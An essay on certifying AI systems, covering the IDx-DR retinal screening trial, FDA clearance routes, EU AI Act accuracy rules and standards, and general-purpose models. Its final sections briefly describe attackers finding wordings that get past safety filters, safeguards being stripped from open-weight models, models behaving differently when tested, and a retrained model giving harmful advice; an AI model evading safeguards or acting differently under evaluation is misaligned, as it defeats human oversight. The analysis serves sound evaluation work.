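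The trial is strong evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three quarters of cases, but much weaker evidence that it finds 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of 85% would flag 173 or more of 198 cases about one time in five. IDx-DR would have had to flag about 179 to rule out that sensitivity with the usual confidence. The protocol gave both sets of figures in advance, so nobody changed the targets afterwards. But a doctor who reads "87.2% (>85%)" will probably think the trial proved that sensitivity is above 85%, so a certificate should state the level that the test ruled out, which here was 75%.

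The result is fairly robust to missing data. Forty patients had no grade from the reading centre. If all of those grades had contradicted the software, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above 75%. For another 33 patients, the software rejected the pictures as too poor to judge, and ten of them had the disease. Under the instructions, doctors should retest or refer such patients. A patient can wait for an appointment, but an emergency braking system has to act at once, so it can't easily use this kind of run-time monitor.

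IDx-DR still missed about one case in eight. The FDA accepted this partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it. Repeating the test on the same day would hardly help, because in a separate study where operators photographed 24 people ten times each, with two cameras, 23 of the people got the same result every time. Testing again the next year is useful mainly if the damage has become easier to see by then. That seems plausible, because the software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was already under threat, compared with 136 of the other 160 cases (85%).

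An almost identical version of the software had 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. Experts in that study graded the same pictures that the software received, so missing damage outside the frame didn't lower its score. In the trial, the reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina, and novices took the software's pictures. A maker free to choose the reference standard after seeing the results could easily have reported the higher figure.

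### What a positive result means in another clinic

A patient who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the same quantity as precision in the COMPAS dispute, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. If *p* is that share,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

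The numerator is the share of all patients whom the test correctly flags, and the denominator is that share plus the share it wrongly flags. Here are the trial's adjusted figures for 1,000 patients in two clinics.

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 240 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 209 | 44 |
| Missed cases | 31 | 6 |
| Wrong flags | 71 | 88 |
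| Positive results that are correct | 209 / 280 = 75% | 44 / 132 = 33% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, yet two thirds of the positive results in the second clinic are wrong. The first column is close to the trial, where 24% of patients had the disease and 73% of positive results were correct before the adjustment. But the 24% is partly due to the trial recruiting higher-risk patients. Among the 500 people who joined in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease, and at that rate about 69% of positive results would be correct.

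The FDA considered false positives a minor risk because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. That is reasonable for one patient, but two unnecessary referrals for every useful one would be a noticeable burden in a district with few specialists.

Results from routine care in the Netherlands fit the arithmetic. Van der Heijden and colleagues compared IDx-DR with three retinal specialists in a diabetes-care programme in Hoorn. On one grading scale, 2.4% of patients had disease that called for referral, and only 12% of positive results were correct. On another scale, 8.1% of patients had such disease, and 30% of positive results were correct. Sensitivity was 91% on the first scale and 68% on the second. The software and photographs were the same, so the definition of a case mattered as much as it did for Epic's sepsis model. Only 898 of the 1,415 patients (63%)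 had photographs that both the experts and the software could use, compared with 92% in the American trial.

IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. The maker also accepts liability for its results by contract, which the review calls exceptional and which gives the maker a good reason to care about errors. Those errors are still hard to count. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* uses data from American practices to study why they take up the test, not how often it is right. Patients with a negative result often have no second examination, so missed cases go undiscovered. A regulator could have specialists regrade a random sample of the negatives, but in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, they would have to check about 136 patients with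 negative results to find one missed case.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

IDx-DR went through De Novo classification, the route for new types of device. Nearly all other medical AI takes the 510(k) route, in which the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use, and if their technology differs, the new one must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data but often doesn't.

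On 5 September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency warns is incomplete, had 1,614 entries. According to a tally by the vendor IntuitionLabs, 1,553 of them (96.2%) had 510(k) clearance, 40 had gone through De Novo, and 21 had premarket approval, the most demanding route. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found the same share among devices authorised through 2025, with 1,376 of 1,430 cleared by 510(k).

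A clearance based on equivalence to an earlier device, the predicate, is about as reliable as the evidence for that predicate. In 2021 the FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR without any new clinical data. The maker tested the software and showed that untrained operators could use the new workflow. It referred back to the original trial for everything else, according to Innolitics. That seems fine for a new interface, but it would be a poor substitute for a trial if the detector had been retrained.

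Judging each new test against its predicate can also let small losses in accuracy add up. Suppose (the figures are invented) that reviewers treat a new test as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% even though every test passed. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but the rules that the FDA wrote for retinal software when it authorised IDx-DR don't set one for sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. They require makers to measure these under realistic conditions and to report confidence intervals.

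Even so, the rules probably do some good. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of a rival test, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. These studies also looked for retinopathy that was more than mild in people without an earlier diagnosis, and used expert readers as the reference. A doctor can therefore compare the two products at least roughly, which buyers can't do with most AI systems.

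For devices in general the evidence is patchier. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, of which 877 had 510(k) clearance. The public summaries reported a clinical study for just over half of the devices, and for almost a quarter they stated that no study had been done. Very few of the studies were randomised. A missing study isn't always a fault, since an engineer can check much of what an image-sharpening program does without patients, but it is harder to excuse for software that tells a doctor where to look for a tumour.

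Lee and colleagues, in a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, matched 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024 with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that more testing before sale would have caught some of the problems. We can't tell from the count how many, because a recall may be for a small software fix or a part unrelated to the AI. The absence of a recall is also weak evidence that a device is accurate when nobody checks for missed cases, as with the retinal tests.

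### Changes agreed in advance

IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol setting how large a change must be before the maker has to return to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan goes further by specifying in advance which significant changes the maker can make without returning. Such a plan is a version of the idea that Bradley Merrill Thompson preferred to the FDA's failed Pre-Cert pilot. The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) recounts.

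The maker submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the maker expects to make
- a protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results that count as a pass, and how users will learn of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination

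If the maker follows the plan and the new version passes, it can release the update without a new submission. Anything else falls under the ordinary rules, and the maker has to work out whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, it needs a new clearance before it sells the changed device. This is how a plan for a retinal test might work in practice:

| Change | What the maker must do |
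|---|---|
| Retrain on more pictures from the same camera, as the plan describes | Run the agreed tests; release the update if it passes |
| The retrained version falls below the agreed sensitivity | Keep it off the market under this plan |
| Add a camera that the plan doesn't mention | Assess the effect; probably make a new submission |
| Detect glaucoma as well | Make a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

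A new camera can matter a lot. LumineticsGo, the successor to IDx-DR, works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study that LumineticsGo's maker ran at eight primary-care practices in 2023.

Change control plans address Jörn Müller-Quade's complaint that re-certification discourages improvement, without treating an old test as valid for a new model. They also depend more heavily on a stated goal than an ordinary clearance does. A maker can check by itself whether sensitivity stays above 85% on a specified set of 2,000 patients, but deciding whether a device is "substantially equivalent" requires a reviewer. The law also guards against drift by letting competitors use only the originally authorised version as a predicate,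 not one the maker changed under its plan.

The weak point is the test data, which the maker can spoil by reusing it, as Cima and colleagues warned about neural networks in aircraft. A good protocol would need test data from new patients from time to time, held by someone other than the maker.

### Devices that write

A generative model can produce any text, so its results can't be sorted into a simple table of right and wrong like those of a retinal test, which gives one of two answers or declines to answer. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

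Software built on a large model can obtain FDA clearance. That same month, DeepHealth obtained 510(k) clearance for a program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The program uses a foundation model, one trained on broad data and then adapted, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Its output is still a set of marks on an image, which a tester can compare with a radiologist's. Software that drafts the whole radiology report is at an earlier stage. In November, Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received a designation that brings closer contact with FDA reviewers but no permission to sell (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

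The FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. On its page about the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. Under the approach the paper describes, the risk of each function would depend on how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting alone, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Evaluation would cover the finished device, and the device maker would be responsible for it even if another company had built the underlying model. This approach is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on context.

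The main idea of *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is to assess medical AI devices in two steps, somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Benchmarking tests the device's knowledge and safety behaviour on fixed sets of questions or cases. Clinical confirmation then checks it on real or realistic patients. For example, the device might run alongside clinicians who don't see its output, or talk to actors who play patients. But exams for doctors don't test abilities that every human candidate has.

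Lenz, who advises device companies, has a more basic objection. A maker is supposed to derive its pass marks from written requirements for the device, and the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks this question should probably come before any discussion of how to test.

For some products an answer seems possible. A maker of report-drafting software could promise that at most one draft in 200 contains a clinically important error, as judged by three radiologists who have the image. Under the counting rule, the maker would need about 920 drafts without such an error to show this with 99% confidence. The radiologists would need to agree with one another fairly often, which specialists don't always do, but they wouldn't need a list of every possible mistake.

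A therapy chatbot is harder to certify. A trial could measure whether patients are less depressed after eight weeks, as a drug trial would, which is a good performance goal. But a few hundred patients would be too few to reveal a reply that encourages one user in 50,000 to harm themselves. The FDA asks in its paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

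It is already trying something similar on a small scale through a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Whether that is wise depends on who is checking the calls. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

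Change control plans work badly for these devices when another company owns the model. The maker of a report-drafting program can't describe in advance an update that its supplier hasn't announced. The FDA is asking whether contracts or technical controls could deal with this, and it proposes that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. The simplest control would be a contract that keeps the tested version available for as long as the device is on sale. Otherwise the supplier could change the model after the device passed, and hospitals would be using a different version even though the device company had changed nothing.

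## Does the EU AI Act set performance goals for certification?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an accuracy requirement for high-risk systems but gives no accuracy figure for any kind of system. Before a company can sell a system that the Act classes as high-risk, someone has to assess whether it meets this and the Act's other requirements. The same few articles have to cover medical software, credit scoring, exam marking and many other uses, whereas IDx-DR had its own trial and targets for one disease and one model of camera.

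### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applications for bookkeeping jobs and marks the most promising ones for a recruiter to read. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. As the program's provider, the company therefore has to take five main steps.

1. State the intended purpose, including the conditions of use. The company's advertising counts as well as its manual, so a slogan about finding the best talent in any profession could commit it to more than bookkeepers.
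2. Manage the risks (Article 9). The company lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether what remains is acceptable. Here the main risk is that the program overlooks suitable people, perhaps more often if they are older or have foreign names.
3. Make the program accurate and robust enough (Article 15), and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use.
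4. Assess whether the program conforms to the Act (Article 43).
5. Sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, the same two letters that appear on toys.

These steps require nearly everything a useful certificate contains, including a threshold. Article 9 requires the company to test the program against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act therefore requires a performance goal but leaves the company to set it.

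The assessment lapses if the company substantially modifies the program. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans work similarly.

### Who does the checking?

For a hiring tool, the company carries out the fourth step alone, through a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the program as documented. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the result is a declaration, not a certification. An employer who sees the CE marking can conclude that the company vouches for the program, but not that anyone else has examined it.

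Some other systems need an outside assessor. The EU calls these assessors notified bodies, because national governments notify the Commission of the organisations they have approved.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exam-marking or credit-scoring software | The provider |
| Software that identifies people remotely by their faces | The provider may do it if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
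| Software that detects skin cancer | Usually a notified body, as part of the assessment under medical-device law |
| Emergency braking in a car | A vehicle approval authority, under separate vehicle rules |

In the second row, the choice of assessor depends on whether standards exist. Until the EU has harmonised standards for the relevant requirements, the maker of a face-recognition system must have it assessed by a notified body.

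The last row means that Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to the braking system. The vehicle rules, which are more specific than the Act, rely on a United Nations regulation on emergency braking. It sets the highest speed at which a car may hit a pedestrian dummy in a test, for a range of approach speeds. So European law can set numerical limits for a system that may contain a neural network, and it does so where regulators have agreed on a single task and a way to test it.

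The Act's 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which matters for AI inside machines and other products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and software meant only for convenience or efficiency has none. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, however its provider describes it.

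EU law often lets makers assess their own products. Authorities check products after they are on sale, and under the AI Act they can fine a provider up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more. But to fine the hiring company for poor accuracy, an authority would have to show that the program's accuracy was inappropriate, without a published figure to compare it with.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

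Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Its robustness requirements include being as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article gives no numbers for any of these requirements.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that clarifies what level of accuracy is appropriate. They divide the problem into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Each choice can look technical but also affect who is harmed by the system's errors.

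Take the metric first. Suppose three recruiters read 1,000 old applications and agree that 100 of the applicants were suitable. The company tries its program on them at two settings, and compares it with a useless program that marks nobody. (The figures are invented.)

| | Marks 150 | Marks 300 | Marks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants found | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Marked applicants who are suitable | 53% | 32% | – |
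| Correct decisions overall | 91% | 79% | 90% |

The bottom row shows what engineers usually call accuracy, and the useless program scores higher on it than the setting that finds 95 suitable people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

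The choice between the first two settings is harder. The second makes the employer read twice as many applications, but it reduces the number of suitable people who never reach a recruiter from 20 to 5. The employer is the company's customer and the applicants aren't, so the company will very likely prefer the first setting if nobody else has a say.

The Act requires the documentation to give accuracy for particular groups of people, and measuring this is another difficulty. If only 10 of the suitable applicants are over 55 and the program finds 6 of them, its rate for that group is 60%, compared with 82% for everyone else. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the test can't show whether the program treats older applicants worse. The company would need many more applications from suitable people over 55, and more still to examine combinations such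 as older women.

The company also has to choose what the program should predict. It could use employers' actual hiring decisions as the reference instead of the three recruiters' opinions, but the program would then learn the employers' prejudices along with their judgement. Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem when it learned to predict when doctors would act.

The company can make all of these choices itself and then declare that finding 80% of suitable applicants is appropriate, perhaps because a tired recruiter would find fewer, which may be true. Customers can complain if the program falls short of the declared figure, but the figure is less useful for comparing products, since a competitor may advertise 91% on a different metric and a different set of applications. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but in April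 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still thought it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

### How standards are supposed to supply the detail

The vague wording is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product laws have usually stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The law on lifts, for example, requires a device that stops the car from falling, and a standard specifies how fast the car may go before the device must act. If the Commission approves such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product that follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Companies may use other methods but must show that those methods are good enough.

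CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, are responsible for writing the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and robustness, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The decision defines accuracy broadly, as the capability of a system to perform the task it was designed for. The accuracy standard must require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their metrics. "Where justified", it must also provide metrics for certain systems, to be measured "against suitably defined levels".

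Under this last clause, a standard could require a hiring tool to find 80% or more of suitable applicants, or at least specify how a company should test for this. The request also allows specifications for particular sectors. CEN and CENELEC may therefore write performance goals if they decide the goals are justified.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standards will set performance goals, because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of values and there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across so many uses. They expect the accuracy standard to cover procedures, such as how to select and validate a metric, and to leave the important choices to providers and eventually to the authorities.

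That forecast is in some tension with the European Commission's own criteria for approving a standard. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission describes a checklist that requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. A standard that required each provider to pick a level and write down its reasons would be reproducible only in a weak sense, because two honest companies with identical programs could reach opposite verdicts.

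### EN 18286, the first standard cited

The Official Journal cited the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how AI providers should set up and maintain a quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that it isn't specific to any sector. It sets management procedures but no performance levels for products, so the hiring company could follow it fully whether its program found 95% or 40% of suitable applicants.

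The Commission's checklist normally calls for requirements about a product's properties, not about the company that makes it. EN 18286 appropriately sets requirements for the company because it covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17, but not with the accuracy requirements in Article 15.

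ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose, although it is also a management standard for AI. The Commission examined it and found that its aims and its idea of risk differ fundamentally from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, while ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are the organisation's own. If the hiring tool overlooked older applicants and none of them ever found out, the company might face little risk even though the applicants were seriously harmed.

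The British standards body BSI (2026) also found practical gaps. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover reporting serious incidents to authorities, and it lets organisations select some of their controls. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, says the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. This improves on a general promise of responsibility because an assessor can check whether the hiring company has a procedure for investigating complaints from rejected applicants, and whether staff use it.

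### The missing standards and the 2026 delay

The standards that could address performance are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. At that point, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development, including those on risk management, accuracy and robustness. One draft, prEN 18229-2, covers both accuracy and robustness.

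The work was late, and when the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found fault with how detailed their technical requirements were, how the drafts fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The EU responded by postponing parts of the law. In Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, it cited the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it, so the standards bodies have less time than the new dates suggest.

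Postponement gives companies time to prepare, but they still don't know what level of performance will be required. The hiring company can set up its quality management system now without being able to find out whether 80% will be good enough.

Some certifiers have gone ahead without the European standards. When Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the Swiss certifier CertX developed a certification scheme for AI systems, they also found that laws and standards listed requirements but not the technical methods for checking them, so they matched the requirements to 95 methods themselves.

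For the hiring tool, one such method might be to reword each application without changing its content and count how often the program's decision changes. Two assessors who agreed on the method could get similar results, which is better than reading meeting minutes. But if rewording removes 4% of suitable applicants from the list, the assessors still need somebody to tell them whether 4% is too many.

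### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Act's reliance on standards in their 2021 paper *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They argued that standards bodies would do the real rule-making. These bodies are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, consumer groups struggle to influence them, and the European Parliament can't veto their standards. A committee can reasonably decide how strong a lift cable should be, but how many suitable older applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject is partly a question about discrimination.

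Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt developed the objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), which describes three ways a standards body could handle a question like this.

- It could answer the question itself, but its technical discussions tend to exclude the public, so its answer would lack democratic legitimacy.
- It could look for an existing consensus and write that down. Where there is none, the decision passes to developers and users, and the standard may create a false sense of safety.
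- It could require minimum tests and public reporting, so that people closer to each use can decide with the results in front of them. This is the option that Laux and colleagues prefer.

If Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right about the accuracy standard, Europe is heading for the second outcome. The private committee would leave the choice of threshold to the hiring company, which has even less claim to make it than the committee does, so the worry that the committee will choose seems slightly misplaced. The third option fits the Act better than one might expect, since providers already have to declare their accuracy in the instructions. But there is no common test, and without one the declared figures can't help an applicant, a trade union or a works council very much.

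The European Commission (2025) replied to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it is "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, and can only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. The group had pointed out that harmonised standards were dealing explicitly with fundamental rights for the first time. It then complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts represented.

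The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, where they could comment but not vote or draft. It said the committee's online platform showed which national body had appointed each expert, but no other affiliations. A questionnaire within the committee suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its members. This counts against the charge that industry dominates the committee, though it doesn't show which members have the time and money to attend every meeting. The Commission also argued that industry should be central to the work because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

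The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that procedures with such influence on EU law should be transparent, and she made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

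The decision does more to address the complaint about process than the objection about legitimacy. Publishing every expert's employer would help outsiders spot conflicts of interest. ICCL, an Irish civil-liberties group, has asked how the Commission will protect the public interest when some participants' business models may conflict with it. But even if the committee were fully transparent, it would still be the one deciding how many overlooked applicants are acceptable, or choosing not to decide.

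Transparency improves once a standard is finished. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the ruling applies once a standard has been cited, so it now covers EN 18286. It doesn't cover drafts, although anyone can comment on those during a public enquiry. The committee has therefore already set any threshold by the time everyone has a right to read the standard.

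### Governments or sector experts?

The Certification Working Group, which has examined how AI could be certified, holds that governments must set the objectives. Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme likewise has a public authority choose the acceptable failure rate. The argument is most convincing when a looser threshold benefits one group, such as employers, and the errors fall on another, such as job applicants, because a legislature at least answers to both.

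The case for having a parliament set every number is less convincing. It would have to learn a great deal about hiring tools, exam marking and skin-cancer detection to set error rates for each, and its figures could be out of date before they took effect. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly argues that the Act covers so many techniques and uses that useful general criteria are hard to derive. It proposes a general principle for determining the right level of accuracy, and treats some other requirements as needing more detail.

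The appropriate performance level depends on the setting, as the melanoma example from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues shows. If the software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower level may be enough. Dermatologists know how many melanomas they miss and what happens to patients who are diagnosed late, so they are much better placed than legislators to propose the two figures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds can't work. That seems right across all high-risk systems, but it doesn't rule out thresholds for a single use, like those in the IDx-DR trial.

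Hiring has no obvious equivalent of the dermatologist. Recruiters are the experts, but they work for employers, and rejected applicants rarely learn whether they were suitable. Legislators could reasonably decide which errors matter and how far results may differ between groups, while experts work out the tests and the level that good systems can reach. American employment guidelines already contain a government figure for differences between groups, the 20% rule of thumb that Tutt borrowed for hiring algorithms.

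The Commission could set such a figure itself. Under Article 41, it can write "common specifications" if suitable standards don't arrive, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this, though it might issue guidance in the meantime and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. If it doesn't write specifications, the first public body to decide what accuracy is appropriate for a hiring tool may be a national authority investigating a complaint, in December 2027 at the earliest, or a court hearing the company's appeal.

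## Can a general-purpose model be certified?

Instead of buying a hiring program, a recruiter can paste the applications into a chatbot and ask for the ten best. The same chatbot will translate a contract, plan a diet, write software and answer a question about drug doses. Its developer sells it as a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

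Anyone who tried to write a certificate like the braking system's for this model would get stuck on the objective, because "gives good answers" is about as vague as "acceptably safe". Even a clear measure, such as the share of questions answered correctly, depends on where the model is used. Suppose the model correctly answers 99% of questions about recipes but only 60% of questions about drug doses. It would be right about 95% of the time in a household where nine in ten questions are about recipes and the rest are about drug doses, but only about 64% of the time in a clinic with the opposite mix.

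In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) gives three reasons why general models are hard to regulate. Their uses appear limitless, nobody can explain scientifically how they work, and companies build the most advanced ones in secret. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but outsiders can't rebuild a leading model to see what affects its behaviour.

A certifier has four main options when a model has no stated objective. It could examine each application, check for particular dangerous abilities, assess the developer's argument that the model is safe, or audit the developer itself.

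### Certifying each application

The most familiar approach is to certify the products that companies build from the model, such as software that drafts radiology reports. Unlike the model itself, a product has a defined objective and context of use. This approach is probably the best option for products with a narrow task.

But a test of the product's own task can miss serious problems. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model that someone retrains on insecure computer code. The model learns to write insecure code, as expected, but for reasons nobody knows, it also advises a user who is unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A certifier testing a coding assistant would have no reason to test its marriage advice.

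Products that use the same model can also fail together. A single update by the supplier could make the certificates of 1,000 products out of date. Hadfield compares general models to electricity, which governments regulate directly, along with the appliances that run on it. Andrew Ng compared them to an electric motor and reached the opposite conclusion. Electricity seems the better comparison for models that thousands of companies reach over the internet, because a fault in the supply affects every appliance at once.

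The main objection is that people often use a general model directly. A recruiter who uses a chatbot, for example, hasn't bought a hiring application, so a certifier of hiring applications would have nothing to examine.

### Limits on dangerous abilities

A certifier could ignore most of what a model does and concentrate on a few things it must not help anyone do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers already work this way under their own safety frameworks. They decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Then they test for those abilities.

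In one such test, a simulated attack, novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of making a biological weapon, with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This provides an objective and a measure, and a standard could add a threshold, such as an increase of at most five percentage points.

A small trial can't check a threshold like that. If 5 out of 50 novices succeed without the model and 8 out of 50 succeed with it, the increase is 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 7 points to an increase of 19. The model could be useless to an attacker, or it could nearly triple the chance of success. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 960 novices in each group.

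If the model does have the ability, the certificate has to cover the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Counting failures works less well for filters than for brakes, because attackers look for a wording that works and then reuse it, while pedestrians don't try to fool the detector. Under the counting rule, a filter that stopped 4,600 harmful requests in a row would meet a limit of one failure in 1,000. But if one wording in 10,000 gets past the filter, 4,600 random tests have a 63% chance of missing it, and an attacker who finds it may succeed every time.

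Safeguards are weaker still if a developer publishes the model's parameters. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A certificate for an open model would therefore have to show that the model lacks the ability, and it could lapse as soon as somebody retrained the model.

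The main objection to limits on abilities is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- automated AI research
- autonomy, including loss of control

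Under the plan, regulators could add areas to the list but never remove any. That would help the list keep up with known dangers, but it would still cover only the areas named on it.

### What a test score can support

Even for a listed danger, the result depends on how the tester words the requests. Researchers have found that small changes in wording can shift a model's refusal rate by 5 to 20 percentage points. A model might refuse 97% of harmful requests in one phrasing but only 80% in another, so a 95% pass mark means little unless the standard also specifies how to choose the wordings. Ideally, the tester would use a large, varied set of wordings that the developer has never seen. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

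Much of the evidence about general models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was once the best known. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A standard with a 95% pass mark would have passed only a model that had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes.

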